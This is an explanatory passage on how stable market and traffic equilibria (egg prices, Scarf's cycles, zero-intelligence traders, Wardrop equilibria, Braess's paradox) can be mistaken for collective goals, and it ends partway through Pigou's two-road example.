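# Stable equilibria and invisible-hand outcomes mistaken for collective goals

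## Stable outcomes, goals and how the two are confused

A collective goal is an outcome that a group as a whole pursues, as distinct from the aims of its members. A crew sailing a ship to port has such a goal, as does a jury working towards a verdict. Other groups reliably arrive at the same result although none of their members aims at it, as buyers and sellers do when the price of a good settles. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, because in both the result returns after a disturbance and arises from many starting points. Crediting a group with a collective goal it does not have is a false positive.

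Egg prices in the United States are a good example. In January 2023 a dozen large eggs cost $4.82 on average, according to the *Average Price* series for eggs in FRED, a public database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. By August of that year the FRED average was $2.04. The price then spiked even higher, to $6.23 in March 2025, and was down to $2.27 by September 2026 (Sergent 2026, *Egg prices dropped. Really*).

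Agriculture experts blame severe outbreaks of avian flu for pushing the price up, according to *Egg prices have tumbled since Trump returned to office. Here's why* (Hernandez, 2026). No official has the job of bringing it back down to about two dollars. Farmers wanted to sell eggs at a profit and shoppers wanted breakfast. Yet a chart of those four years looks much as it would if somebody had been steering the price. Two returns are a small sample, and the second low was about 11% above the first, so it would be rash to call two dollars the equilibrium price.

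### A ball in a bowl

The vocabulary for stable outcomes comes from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems whose condition changes over time according to some rule. A *state* is a full description of the system at one moment. For a ball in a bowl, it is where the ball is and how fast it is moving. A ball released on the side of the bowl rolls back and forth until friction leaves it at the bottom. The bottom is an *attractor*, a state (or a set of states, like the regular swing of a wound clock's pendulum) towards which a system moves from many starting points. The *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points that lead to the attractor. For the ball, this is roughly the inside of the bowl, excluding any start fast enough to carry it over the rim. A *perturbation* is a disturbance that pushes the system away from where it was or was heading, such as a flick of the finger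 or an outbreak of flu.

An *equilibrium* is a state that persists because nothing in it pushes it to change. Among people or programs, the word means an arrangement in which nobody would gain by being the only one to act differently. Equilibria and attractors overlap but are not the same. A ball balanced on top of an upturned bowl is in equilibrium, but a breath of air would knock it off, and only stable equilibria look like goal pursuit.

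A little mathematics shows how little it takes to get the look. Fill the bowl with syrup, so that the ball creeps instead of swinging, and let *x* be its distance from the bottom. Near the bottom the ball moves inward at a speed roughly proportional to that distance:

dx/dt = −kx, and therefore x(t) = x₀e^(−kt),

where *k* is a positive number that depends on the shape of the bowl and the thickness of the syrup. Whatever the starting distance x₀, it shrinks towards zero. A shove only sets a new x₀ and the shrinking resumes. Zero is special in this equation for one reason, which is that the slope vanishes there.

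A cup of tea cooling to room temperature follows the same equation as a room under an idealised heating controller that measures the gap between the actual temperature and a chosen one and responds in proportion to it. Only the controller has a setting that somebody can change, but the two temperature curves can match exactly, so nobody can tell from the curve alone which system produced it.

### Two signs of a goal, and a marble that shows both

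In the mid-twentieth century, several writers hoped to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone. They wanted a definition that would cover a hunting animal, a developing embryo and a homing torpedo without attributing a mind to the embryo or implying that the future causes the present. The main figures in this debate were Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, and *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) revisits it. The debate produced two signs of goal-directedness.

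*Plasticity* means reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. *Persistence* means returning to a course towards an end state after being pushed off it. Duke University's *Teleology*, a page on the biologist Daniel McShea's research, illustrates persistence with a trip to the post office in which the traveller stops for a newspaper, takes a phone call and finds a road closed, but still gets there. Nagel's favourite example was the proportion of water in mammalian blood, which stays at about 90%. If it rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the proportion returns to about 90%.

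A marble in a bowl passes the test of plasticity and persistence, though nobody thinks it has a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau explains that the marble reaches the bottom from any side, which is plasticity, and returns there when something knocks it away, which is persistence. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel took the problem seriously and conceded that if the label "goal-directed" covered nearly every process that settles down, it would no longer distinguish anything.

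Reading persistence strictly doesn't rule out egg markets, though it may rule out marbles. Okasha's wording requires that *internal* compensatory adjustments keep the system on course. A marble has no internal parts to adjust, but the farms, wholesalers and shops in an egg market are adjusting all the time.

Nagel's remedy was to demand that the variables governing the system be independent of one another, so that the value of one at a given moment leaves the others free. Bedau tries this demand in a series of versions and finds a counterexample to each:

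- Suppose the system must have at least two independent variables. Then a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since its length varies with the temperature while gravity does not.
- Suppose it must have two independent *restoring* forces. Hang a steel bob over a magnet, and gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
- Requiring the restoring forces to work in coordination excludes the magnetic pendulum. But it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood and not to each other.
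- Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones excludes most real goal-directed systems, because balancing disturbances is exactly what they do.

Nagel's last version allowed for that balance, so long as the structure of the system produced it and not a bare law of nature. His example was the Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, the balance disappears. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, since nothing brings it back if the bowl is smashed.

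This matters more for groups than for pendulums, because these repairs all add some kind of complexity, and markets and road networks already have plenty. If adding a rubber band can't make a pendulum goal-directed, it's not obvious that a thousand independently varying farms make a market goal-directed.

Another response is that a stable system has a goal whenever somebody cares where it settles. Bedau objects that undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and that caring where a marble ends up doesn't give the marble a goal. He thinks the behavioural accounts fail because they leave out value. Okasha doubts the starting point, because Nagel and his opponents all assumed they already knew which systems were goal-directed and tested their definitions against that assumption. The complaint is fair, and some philosophers do treat attractors as weak goals. But they still need a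 way to distinguish the marble from the traveller to the post office, and plasticity and persistence don't provide one.

### Invisible hands and hidden hands

If nothing was steering the price of eggs, its return needs another explanation. Explanations of this type are usually called invisible-hand explanations, after a phrase of Adam Smith's. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he described a merchant who invests at home for his own security and profit and thereby adds to the income of the whole country, "an end which was no part of his intention". Nine years earlier, the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson had written that nations stumble upon institutions that result from human action but not from any human design.

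Friedrich Hayek took up Ferguson's phrase in the 1960s to criticize the old division of everything into the natural and the artificial. Money and language fit neither category. Unlike weather, they would not exist without people, but nobody planned them. Hayek's point helps explain the false positive. Somebody who has only these two categories will see that a market is a human product and conclude that some person or group must have intended its outcome.

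In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, Nozick (1994) gives the modern definition, restating an account he had published twenty years earlier. An invisible-hand explanation takes a pattern that seems to require conscious design and shows how it arises or survives through the interactions of agents who have no such pattern in mind. Nozick describes two kinds of process. A filter eliminates whatever does not fit the pattern, as natural selection does. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its local conditions, which changes the conditions of its neighbours, and together the adjustments produce the pattern. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which households with mild preferences about their neighbours can sort themselves into sharply divided districts.

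In 1978, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit made a related distinction between two forms of invisible-hand explanation, which *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) lists as "aggregate" and "functional-evolutionary". An aggregate explanation describes how many separate actions add up to a structure. A functional-evolutionary explanation describes why the structure lasts, by pointing to what it does for the society that has it. People easily confuse the two. *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1997) argues that conservative uses of the invisible-hand idea against social planners depend on failing to separate them. Showing that nobody designed an institution does not show that it survives because it is useful, much less that the group keeps it *in order to* benefit from it.

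An invisible-hand explanation doesn't rule out a goal, however. Nozick notes that one could explain an individual person this way, as the product of many smaller processes, none of which is an agent, and people have goals if anything does. He also sketches how a ruling class might form without anyone intending it, as wealthy parents choose schools and directors recruit people like themselves, and might then maintain itself deliberately. So the fact that nobody designed something doesn't settle whether it has a goal now. Nozick also observes that everyone in a group may aim at a pattern, and the pattern may come about, without their aiming having produced it. A wish shared by a group's members doesn't by itself become a goal of the group.

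Nozick's opposite case is the *hidden-hand* explanation, which shows that somebody designed events that seem accidental or unconnected. Recent egg prices may be an example. In June 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) and 17 state attorneys general sued three producers, Cal-Maine, Hickman's and Versova, and filed proposed settlements at the same time. The complaint alleges that the companies conspired to inflate the daily price quotations of Urner Barry, a market reporting firm whose figures affect what shops and restaurants pay. They allegedly placed large numbers of bids on spot markets, many of them in the hours before Urner Barry published, and spread the bids among several companies to make demand look broad. The flu could still have raised prices at the same time as a conspiracy. But if the allegations are true, part of what looked like the result of many separate decisions came from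 a few firms pursuing an outcome together, which nobody could have detected from a chart of retail prices.

Nozick also raises a mixed case, in which designers set up an institution whose incentives lead people to produce a certain pattern without noticing it. The designers see the pattern and have it as their goal, but nothing so far makes it the group's goal.

### When commentators give the market a will

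*Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006), a study of the language of stock-market commentary, bears on how readily people make the false positive. It separated agent metaphors, which describe a price movement as a deliberate act ("the Nasdaq climbed higher"), from object metaphors, which describe it as the motion of an object under outside forces ("the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff"). It used indices rather than single companies because "Apple picked up its pace" might refer to Apple's staff, but nobody supposes that the employees of hundreds of listed firms are acting in concert.

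Their first experiment tested what such language does to an audience. Cornell undergraduates saw six days of Nasdaq prices, three rising and three falling, each with a line of commentary that used agent metaphors, object metaphors or none. Some students saw the prices as a graph and others as a table. They then forecast the next day's close on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher), with 4 meaning no change. (The paper reports 64 participants, but the degrees of freedom in its tests imply more than a hundred.) The gap between forecasts after rising days and forecasts after falling days measures how far students expected the trend to go on:

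| Commentary | Gap with a graph | Gap with a table |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphors | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphors | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphors | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Daily market movements are close to a random walk, in which today's direction doesn't help predict tomorrow's, so students should have expected almost no continuation. Among students shown a graph, those who read that the index had "climbed", or a similar description, expected roughly three times as much continuation as the others.

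The finding that agent language shifts forecasts looks sound, but the reason for it is less certain. Morris and colleagues think such language triggers the mental habits people use to interpret actions, which lead them to expect an inner drive to carry on. Students may instead have taken the wording as a hint of what the commentator believed and deferred to that belief. They answer that deference should work as well with a table as with a graph. But for the students' own forecasts, the difference between graph and table was not statistically reliable, and agent language affected those forecasts largely through what students thought the commentator expected.

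The other three studies examined what prompts the language. The researchers collected 1,454 descriptions of the main indices from a nightly CNBC programme in the first half of 2000, and a coder classed 569 as agent metaphors and 433 as object metaphors. The more an index had gained, the larger the share of agent metaphors (a correlation of 0.27) and the smaller the share of object metaphors (−0.33). Another 774 descriptions from the following winter, after a long market downturn, showed the same pattern, but the direction and range of the day's prices together accounted for under 4% of the variation in agent language in that sample.

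The last study asked 70 Stanford undergraduates to describe charts aloud, as a commentator would. Coders rated their accounts of rising charts as more agent-like than their accounts of falling ones (2.71 against 1.49 on average), and the difference was wider when the movement was steady. It made no difference whether the students believed that a rise was good news (more jobs in Silicon Valley) or bad (energy shortages and blackouts), so wishful thinking doesn't explain the result.

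An upward trend is very weak grounds for seeing a goal in a price, since rising has no more to do with having a goal than falling does. By this pattern, people would have used words like "fell" and "tumbled" for egg prices dropping back to two dollars, even though that return looks goal-like. The experiments concern trends, not returns to an equilibrium, so they don't measure how often people mistake an attractor for a purpose. They do suggest that the impression of a will behind a price is poor evidence that there is one.

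Neither the impression, nor the two traditional signs, nor an invisible-hand account of how an outcome arose can settle whether a group pursues that outcome. What must the group have, besides an outcome that keeps coming back, to count as pursuing it?

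## How market prices settle with nobody aiming at them

The quickest way to see how a price can settle with nothing steering it is to work one market through by hand. Suppose that at a price of *p* dollars a crate, buyers want 100 − 2p crates of some good and sellers offer 3p. The gap between the two is the *excess demand*:

(100 − 2p) − 3p = 100 − 5p.

If excess demand is positive, some buyers go home empty-handed and offer a little more next time. If it is negative, sellers are stuck with unsold crates and accept a little less. Let the price change each round by 0.1 times the excess demand:

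next price = p + 0.1 × (100 − 5p) = 10 + 0.5p.

The price stays put only at 20, where buyers want 60 crates and sellers offer 60.

| Round | Low start | High start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 40.00 |
| 1 | 15.00 | 30.00 |
| 2 | 17.50 | 25.00 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 22.50 |
| 4 | 19.38 | 21.25 |
| 5 | 19.69 | 20.63 |

Every round halves the distance to 20. This is the ball in syrup again, moving in steps.

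Now suppose a disease strikes and sellers offer 15 fewer crates at every price, so that supply is 3p − 15 and excess demand is 115 − 5p. At 20 dollars buyers are 15 crates short, so the price climbs to 21.50, then 22.25, and settles at 23, with 54 crates changing hands. Unlike a heating controller, the market has no setting to return to. Twenty was the price at which the original supply and demand curves crossed, and when a curve shifts, the equilibrium shifts too. On this account, egg prices came back down because the supply of eggs recovered. If the flu had permanently raised farms' costs, the price would have settled at a higher but equally stable level.

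Whether the price settles also depends on how fast it adjusts. If the multiplier is 0.4 instead of 0.1 and the price starts at 10, excess demand is 50, so the price jumps to 30. There is then a glut of 50, so the price drops back to 10, and it keeps alternating between the two forever. With any multiplier above 0.4, the swings grow. The buyers, the sellers and the equilibrium are the same as before, but the price no longer settles at the equilibrium.

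Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, points out in a footnote that the standard model doesn't specify who changes prices. If every participant takes prices as given, nobody is left to change them. The traditional solution is a fictional auctioneer, associated with the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, who calls out prices, hears how much everyone would buy and sell, and adjusts the prices until the two amounts match. Nobody trades until then. Economists call this process *tâtonnement*, or groping. The auctioneer would have a goal, zero excess demand, but economists invented that figure to fill a gap in the model.

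### When prices settle and when they circle

Real economies contain many goods, and the price of butter affects the demand for margarine. Two goods are *gross substitutes* if a rise in the price of either increases the excess demand for the other. Block, Arrow and Hurwicz (1959), in *On the Stability of the Competitive Equilibrium, II*, proved that if all goods are gross substitutes, prices reach equilibrium from any starting point. Prices needn't move in proportion to excess demand for this to work. It is enough that each price rises when its good is scarce and falls when it is in surplus, at a rate that varies continuously. (Continuous adjustment also rules out the overshooting in the example above, where the price moved in jumps.)

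A year later, Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, gave a counterexample for goods that are not substitutes. His economy has three people and three goods. The first person owns one unit of good 1 and wants only goods 1 and 2, in equal amounts, like cups and saucers. The second owns good 2 and likewise wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1.

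The first person earns p₁ by selling the unit of good 1, and can therefore afford p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of each of the two goods. Adding up all three people gives the excess demand for good 1:

p₃/(p₁ + p₃) − p₂/(p₁ + p₂).

Rotating the subscripts gives the other two. All three are zero exactly when the prices are equal. Scarf lets each price change at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good and shows that two quantities stay constant. One is p₁² + p₂² + p₃², which is constant because people spend exactly what they earn. The other is the product p₁p₂p₃.

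The prices never settle, because neither the sum of their squares nor their product can change. If we choose units so that the sum of squares is 3, every price is 1 at equilibrium, so the product is 1. Any other set of prices with the same sum of squares has a smaller product. Prices that start anywhere else therefore circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

The 1959 theorem doesn't apply here because cups and saucers are used together. When the price of good 2 rises, the first person can afford fewer pairs and so wants less of good 1 as well. Scarf gives further examples, with smoother preferences and less lopsided holdings, in which prices move away from the equilibrium and end up in a repeating cycle. He concluded that instability was probably fairly common, but he also listed cases known to be stable. These include any economy with just two goods, which the worked market of crates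 and dollars effectively is.

Scarf left open whether real markets behave like his examples, the adjustment rule is wrong, or people's tastes never fit together so awkwardly. Kumar and Shubik (2004) give some support for blaming the rule. In *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, they studied Scarf's economy and a second one, and found that a given equilibrium can be unstable under one way of adjusting prices and stable under another. But the cycles aren't just an artefact of the fictional auctioneer. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports an experiment in which people traded in a live market built on Scarf's example, with no auctioneer and with deals struck before equilibrium. Average prices orbited and converged where the model predicted they would, and the orbits ran in the predicted direction.

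Scarf's example counts against treating stability as a sign of a collective goal. The people in his economy pursue their own ends as single-mindedly as people in an economy of substitutes, but they want certain goods together, such as cups and saucers. If a price's return to equilibrium were evidence that a group was pursuing that price, the group would lose its goal when its members began to want those goods together.

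### Traders with no strategy

Laboratory markets settle without an auctioneer, often quickly. The economist Vernon Smith ran some of the best-known, published in 1962, as *double auctions*, where buyers may announce bids and sellers may announce asking prices at any time. A new bid has to beat the best one standing, and a deal happens whenever somebody accepts an offer. Each buyer knows only what the good is worth to them, and each seller knows only what it costs them. In one session with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, the predicted equilibrium price was $2.00. The first deals were at $1.70 and $1.80, and prices approached $2.00 over five trading periods.

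It would be natural to put this down to the shrewdness of the traders. Gode and Sunder (1993) tested that idea by taking the shrewdness away. They replaced the people with programs that named prices at random, which they called "zero-intelligence" traders. There were twelve traders, half buyers and half sellers, in each of five markets with different supply and demand. The programs remembered nothing and learned nothing. They came in two types:

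- *Unconstrained* programs named any price up to 200, including prices at which they would lose money.
- *Constrained* programs also chose at random, but a buyer never bid more than the good was worth to it and a seller never asked less than its cost.

Graduate business students traded in parallel sessions, with four minutes per period against the programs' 30 seconds.

The main measure was *allocative efficiency*, the traders' total profit as a share of the most they could have made. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives a small example. Five buyers' units are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers' units cost 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best arrangement trades three units, pairing 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5, for a total gain of 15. If 10 is paired with 9, 8 with 7 and so on, all five units trade and nobody loses, but the total gain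 is only 5, an efficiency of 33%. So a rule against losses can't guarantee an efficient market by itself.

Yet the constrained programs' average efficiency was 98.7%, compared with 97.6% for the students and 78.3% for the unconstrained programs, according to *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2004). In a market with a predicted price of 80, the unconstrained programs' prices jumped about and never converged, while the constrained programs' prices stayed around 80 and varied less as each trading period went on.

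Prices settle because of how the auction sorts random bids. A constrained buyer bids 5 on average for a unit worth 10, and 1 for a unit worth 2. Since only the highest bid stands, the buyers who value the good most tend to trade first, and so do the sellers with the lowest costs, for the same reason. Once they have left, the remaining values and costs are closer together, so prices have less room to vary. The last deals of a period therefore tend to fall near the equilibrium, even though no trader has been looking for it.

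Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure. Their claim about prices has held up worst. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the programs' average price can be far from equilibrium, by an amount that can be predicted from probability theory. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers, so competition should drive the price down to 50. Constrained sellers never ask for less than 50 and usually ask for more, so the average price has to be above 50. Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a slightly cleverer program that has a target profit margin and adjusts it in response to recent bids and deals. Groups of these programs came much closer to human results.

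Another test removed the sorting effect. As Duffy recounts, Brewer and colleagues (2002) replaced every unit as soon as somebody traded it, so that the high-value buyers and low-cost sellers never left the market. The constrained programs' prices then showed no tendency to converge. Human traders' prices converged readily in the same market and adjusted when the experimenters disturbed it.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that the programs' prices converged even in the original set-up. The median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for constrained programs and 1.70 for people. They ask whether anyone would say the price of wheat had settled if one buyer paid $624, the next $371 and the next $736, the last deal of the day was close to equilibrium, and the same thing happened again the next day. Their argument is the stronger one.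 The programs' prices narrow towards equilibrium within each period, but nothing carries over to the next, and Smith's human traders needed some learning to bring prices back to equilibrium.

The efficiency result is sturdier, though it depends on a detail that most readers had missed. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, repeated the experiment with 200 constrained traders. In the original, each deal wiped out all standing bids and asks, so traders who hadn't yet made a deal drew new random prices. Mean efficiency in the replication was 91.0% with that rule and 49.7% when offers stayed on the books. Gode and Sunder had described the rule as a simplification, but its large effect supports their broader view that a market's rules can matter more than its traders' intelligence. Sunder (2023), in *The importance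 of structural rationality*, takes the more measured position that some market outcomes are robust to how intelligent the traders are and others are sensitive to it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the rule against losses belongs to the market or to the traders. Gode and Sunder treated it as discipline that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that no market could impose it, because the organisers don't know what the good is worth to each buyer and have no reason to turn away somebody carrying more money than that. They argue that the rule describes the traders, who refuse deals that would leave them worse off. Tubaro agrees that this takes some rationality, although much less than seeking the best possible deal. That seems right, and it makes "zero intelligence" a misnomer. But whoever enforces the rule, it concerns only each trader's own gains and losses, not a price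 of 80, efficiency or any other trader's profit. If the programs have any aim, it is to avoid losing money, and a dozen of them trading at random within that limit produce a near-maximal total profit.

Near-random traders can also reproduce outcomes that commentators often attribute to market mood. In laboratory markets for an asset whose underlying value falls over time, inexperienced people tend to push the price far above that value before it crashes. Duffy and Utku Ünver got similar bubbles and crashes from programs that could feel neither euphoria nor panic. The programs' prices were partly random and partly pulled towards the previous period's average, and the programs became less likely to buy as the end of trading approached.

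### Does a market choose like one person?

A group might still behave so consistently that it makes sense to treat it as a single chooser. Economists have long done something like this in many models of whole economies, replacing millions of consumers with one "representative individual" whose choices stand in for everyone's combined. If this substitution were generally sound, we might be tempted to say that the market has preferences of its own, and perhaps goals.

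It isn't generally sound, and two people are enough to show why. Ann owns ten apples and likes to eat two apples with every loaf of bread. Ben owns ten loaves and likes two loaves with every apple. Each sells some of what they own to buy the other good. Here is what they would want at two different sets of prices:

| | Apples $2, loaves $1 | Apples $1, loaves $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 apples, 4 loaves | 5 apples, 2.5 loaves |
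| Ben | 2.5 apples, 5 loaves | 4 apples, 8 loaves |
| Together | 10.5 apples, 9 loaves | 9 apples, 10.5 loaves |

Ann and Ben have $30 to spend between them in either case. At the first prices they pick 10.5 apples and 9 loaves, although 9 apples and 10.5 loaves would have cost only $28.50. At the second prices they pick 9 apples and 10.5 loaves, although the first basket would now have cost only $28.50. A single shopper who did this would violate the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, because she would be choosing each basket over the other when she could afford both. Ann and Ben each obey the axiom, but their combined choice changes because expensive apples make Ann richer and expensive bread makes Ben richer.

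The pair's equilibrium is also unstable. If apples and loaves cost the same, Ann and Ben together want exactly the ten of each that exist. But if apples become slightly more expensive, they want more than ten apples, which pushes the price up further.

Ann and Ben's case reflects a general result. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that little of individual consumers' consistency carries over to their total demand. Kirman lists three properties that do. Total excess demand varies continuously with prices, its total value is zero, and only relative prices matter. Any function with these properties is the total excess demand of some collection of ordinary consumers, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that this holds even when everyone has identical tastes and nearly identical incomes.

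Kirman thought the representative individual deserved "a decent burial". One of his objections bears directly on collective goals. A group's purchases can match those of a single consistent chooser even though no member of the group shares that chooser's preferences. Michael Jerison constructed a case in 1984 in which this representative prefers situation *a* to situation *b* while every member of the group prefers *b* to *a*.

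Adding up people's demands does work under some conditions. W. M. Gorman identified the main ones in the 1950s and 1960s, and Jackson and Yariv (2018) restate them in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*. Roughly, an extra dollar has to change spending in the same way whoever receives it, rich or poor. Total demand then doesn't depend on who has the money, and the problem with Ann and Ben disappears. Adding up also works if everyone's share of total income is fixed and each person divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they get. Kirman doubts that many economists would find either assumption plausible.

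Jackson and Yariv look for a slightly different representative, one whose preferences are of the same kind as the members', and find that this is even harder to get. Suppose two people share a reward, and each has a fixed degree of risk aversion regardless of the stakes, 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. If their preferences are given equal weight, the pair's combined risk aversion by Jackson and Yariv's formula is 0.5 when the reward is 1 and about 0.24 when it is 100. The pair therefore becomes less risk-averse as the stakes rise, even though neither member does. When each person consumes a separate share, a representative of this kind exists only if everyone's satisfaction rises in a straight line with what they get, which rules out most of the preferences economists use.

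The best case for orderly markets relies on people being different. Kirman reports results by Werner Hildenbrand and Jean-Michel Grandmont in which spreading out incomes or tastes makes total demand better behaved. In one of Grandmont's examples, preferences are so widely dispersed that all goods become gross substitutes in the aggregate, as the 1959 theorem requires, and the equilibrium is unique and stable. The individuals in it only have to keep within their budgets, not maximise anything, much as the random traders only had to avoid losses.

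Kirman adds that if this spreading of tastes is taken to its limit, the whole economy's demand matches that of a single textbook consumer. Someone who saw only the totals could find consumer preferences that fit them exactly, and use those preferences to predict what the economy would buy at any prices. But the fit would come from how widely people's tastes differ, and nobody in the economy need have those preferences.

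## How traffic minimises a quantity that no driver cares about

Suppose 4,000 people drive from A to B every morning, through either C or D. Each route has a narrow road, which takes x/100 minutes when x cars are on it, and a wide road, which takes 45 minutes however busy it is. The narrow road comes first on the route through C and last on the route through D. *Selfish routing* (Nowé, 2012) uses this network to show how drivers settle into a pattern.

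If 3,000 drivers go through C and 1,000 through D, their trips take 75 and 55 minutes. Some of the 3,000 will notice and switch. The switching stops when 2,000 drivers use each route and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Anyone who changed route after that would arrive slightly later, because the other narrow road would then have 2,001 cars on it.

Transport planners call this a *Wardrop equilibrium*, a traffic pattern in which every route in use takes equally long and no unused route is faster. J. G. Wardrop stated the principle in 1952, although the economist Frank Knight had described the same idea in the 1920s. Planners still use it to predict where commuters will drive, as Correa and Stier-Moses explain in *Wardrop Equilibria* (2010).

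The even split shows both traditional signs of a goal. Drivers reach it from any starting split, and if roadworks push traffic onto one route for a month, the even split returns afterwards. It doesn't matter which drivers take which route. The number of ways to choose 2,000 drivers out of 4,000 has more than 1,200 digits, and every choice gives the same 65-minute trip.

The drivers have to switch gradually for traffic to settle. If all 4,000 start on the route through C, their trips take 85 minutes while the route through D is empty. If they all react by switching to D the next morning, they all switch back the morning after. A market price that adjusts too fast swings back and forth in the same way.

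### A sum that falls whenever a driver saves time

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, found a quantity that is always at its lowest when traffic is in a Wardrop equilibrium. Let t(x) be the time a road takes with x cars on it, and let f be the number of cars actually using it. Beckmann's function is

the sum, over all roads, of ∫₀ᶠ t(x) dx.

In the network above, each narrow road contributes 2,000²/200 = 20,000 minutes and each wide road contributes 45 × 2,000 = 90,000, so the sum is 220,000. With 3,000 drivers on one route and 1,000 on the other, it is 230,000.

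The minutes in Beckmann's function are hard to interpret. *Network Traffic, Congestion, and Potential Games* (Wolitzky, 2022) interprets them as the total travel time if cars joined each road one at a time and each was slowed only by the cars already there. On a narrow road, the first driver would get through almost instantly and the 2,000th would need 20 minutes, so the average would be about 10 minutes and the total about 20,000. On the real road, all 2,000 drivers take 20 minutes, for a total of 40,000.

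The equilibrium minimises this quantity because when a driver switches routes, the old travel time drops out of the sum and the new one enters it, so the sum falls by the time the driver saves. (The match is exact if we add up the cars one by one, and very close if we use the integral.) If anyone can save time by switching, the sum can go lower, so at its lowest point nobody can. Because extra traffic never makes a road faster, the sum is bowl-shaped, and the switching can't get stuck at a low point above the minimum.

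The traffic pattern drivers settle into does not generally minimise their total travel time. One more driver on a narrow road with 2,000 cars spends 20 minutes there and adds a hundredth of a minute to each of the 2,000 other trips, or another 20 minutes in total. Roughgarden and Tardos show in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* that this added delay is essentially the only difference between that pattern and the one with the lowest total travel time. Drivers ignore the delay they cause others unless something like a toll makes them pay for it.

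Each driver cares about how long their own trip takes, and a city might care about the total time of all trips. Traffic minimises a third quantity, Beckmann's function, which neither the driver nor the city has any reason to care about.

### A free road that makes everyone late

With two separate routes, the even split also happens to minimise total travel time, so an observer might think the drivers were collectively trying to keep it down. Adding one road is enough to make the two quantities reach their minimums under different traffic patterns.

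If a link that takes no time to cross opens from C to D, drivers can take the narrow road to C, cross to D and take the other narrow road to B. The first person to try this gets to work in about 40 minutes instead of 65, and others follow. The table shows what happens as more drivers switch, assuming the rest stay evenly divided between the old routes.

| Drivers using the link | Trip with the link (min) | Trip by an old route (min) | Beckmann's function | Total travel time (min) |
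|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 220,000 | 260,000 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 208,125 | 258,750 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 197,500 | 260,000 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 180,000 | 270,000 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 160,000 | 320,000 |

The link is the faster choice in every row, so drivers keep switching until all 4,000 use it. Each trip now takes 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened, but a driver who switched back to an old route while the others stayed put would take 85. Beckmann's function has fallen from 220,000 to 160,000, while total travel time has risen from 260,000 to 320,000 minutes.

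Beckmann's function is an *as-if objective*, a quantity that a system's behaviour happens to minimise or maximise, whether or not anything seeks it. If it were the drivers' collective goal, the new road would be a great success for the group, even though it made every driver late. With 500 drivers on the link, total travel time would have been slightly lower than without it, but traffic doesn't stay at that level because each of the other 3,500 drivers can save more than 20 minutes by joining them.

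The German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered this effect in 1968, in a paper that Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (2005). The link he added to his network took at least 10 units of time to cross, and opening it lengthened every driver's trip from 83 units to 92. The effect depended on the amount of traffic. Braess analysed his network with 2, 6 and 20 units of traffic, and drivers ended up worse off than necessary only with 6. In *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess recalls that he didn't know Wardrop's or Beckmann's work at the time, and considers this lucky.

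It is unclear how often real roads do this. Wolitzky calls the evidence mostly anecdotal. One well-known simulation found that closing Main Street in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would speed up traffic to Boston, but he thinks it is debatable how convincing such simulations should be. The argument here doesn't depend on how often this happens, because it needs only one possible case in which a group's as-if objective and its members' interests move in opposite directions.

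The same thing can happen without drivers. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device that Joel Cohen and Paul Horowitz invented in 1991. A spring hangs from a support, a short string hangs from the spring, and a second spring hangs from the string and holds a heavy weight. Two longer strings hang slack, one from the support to the top of the lower spring and the other from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise, because the longer strings pull taut and the springs, which had each carried the whole load, now hang side by side and carry half each.

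This is mathematically the same network, with force in place of traffic and length in place of travel time. Tying the short string back on lowers the weight, just as opening the link lengthens the commute. The springs settle as reliably as the drivers do, and they have no shared goal.

### How far from the best

In the network with the link, the drivers' total travel time is about 24% above the lowest possible. The excess is larger in an older example with just two roads, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Roughgarden's *Selfish Routing* (2002) presents it as a drive from a suburb to a railway station. The long highway always takes an hour. The short road's travel time in hours equals the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do.

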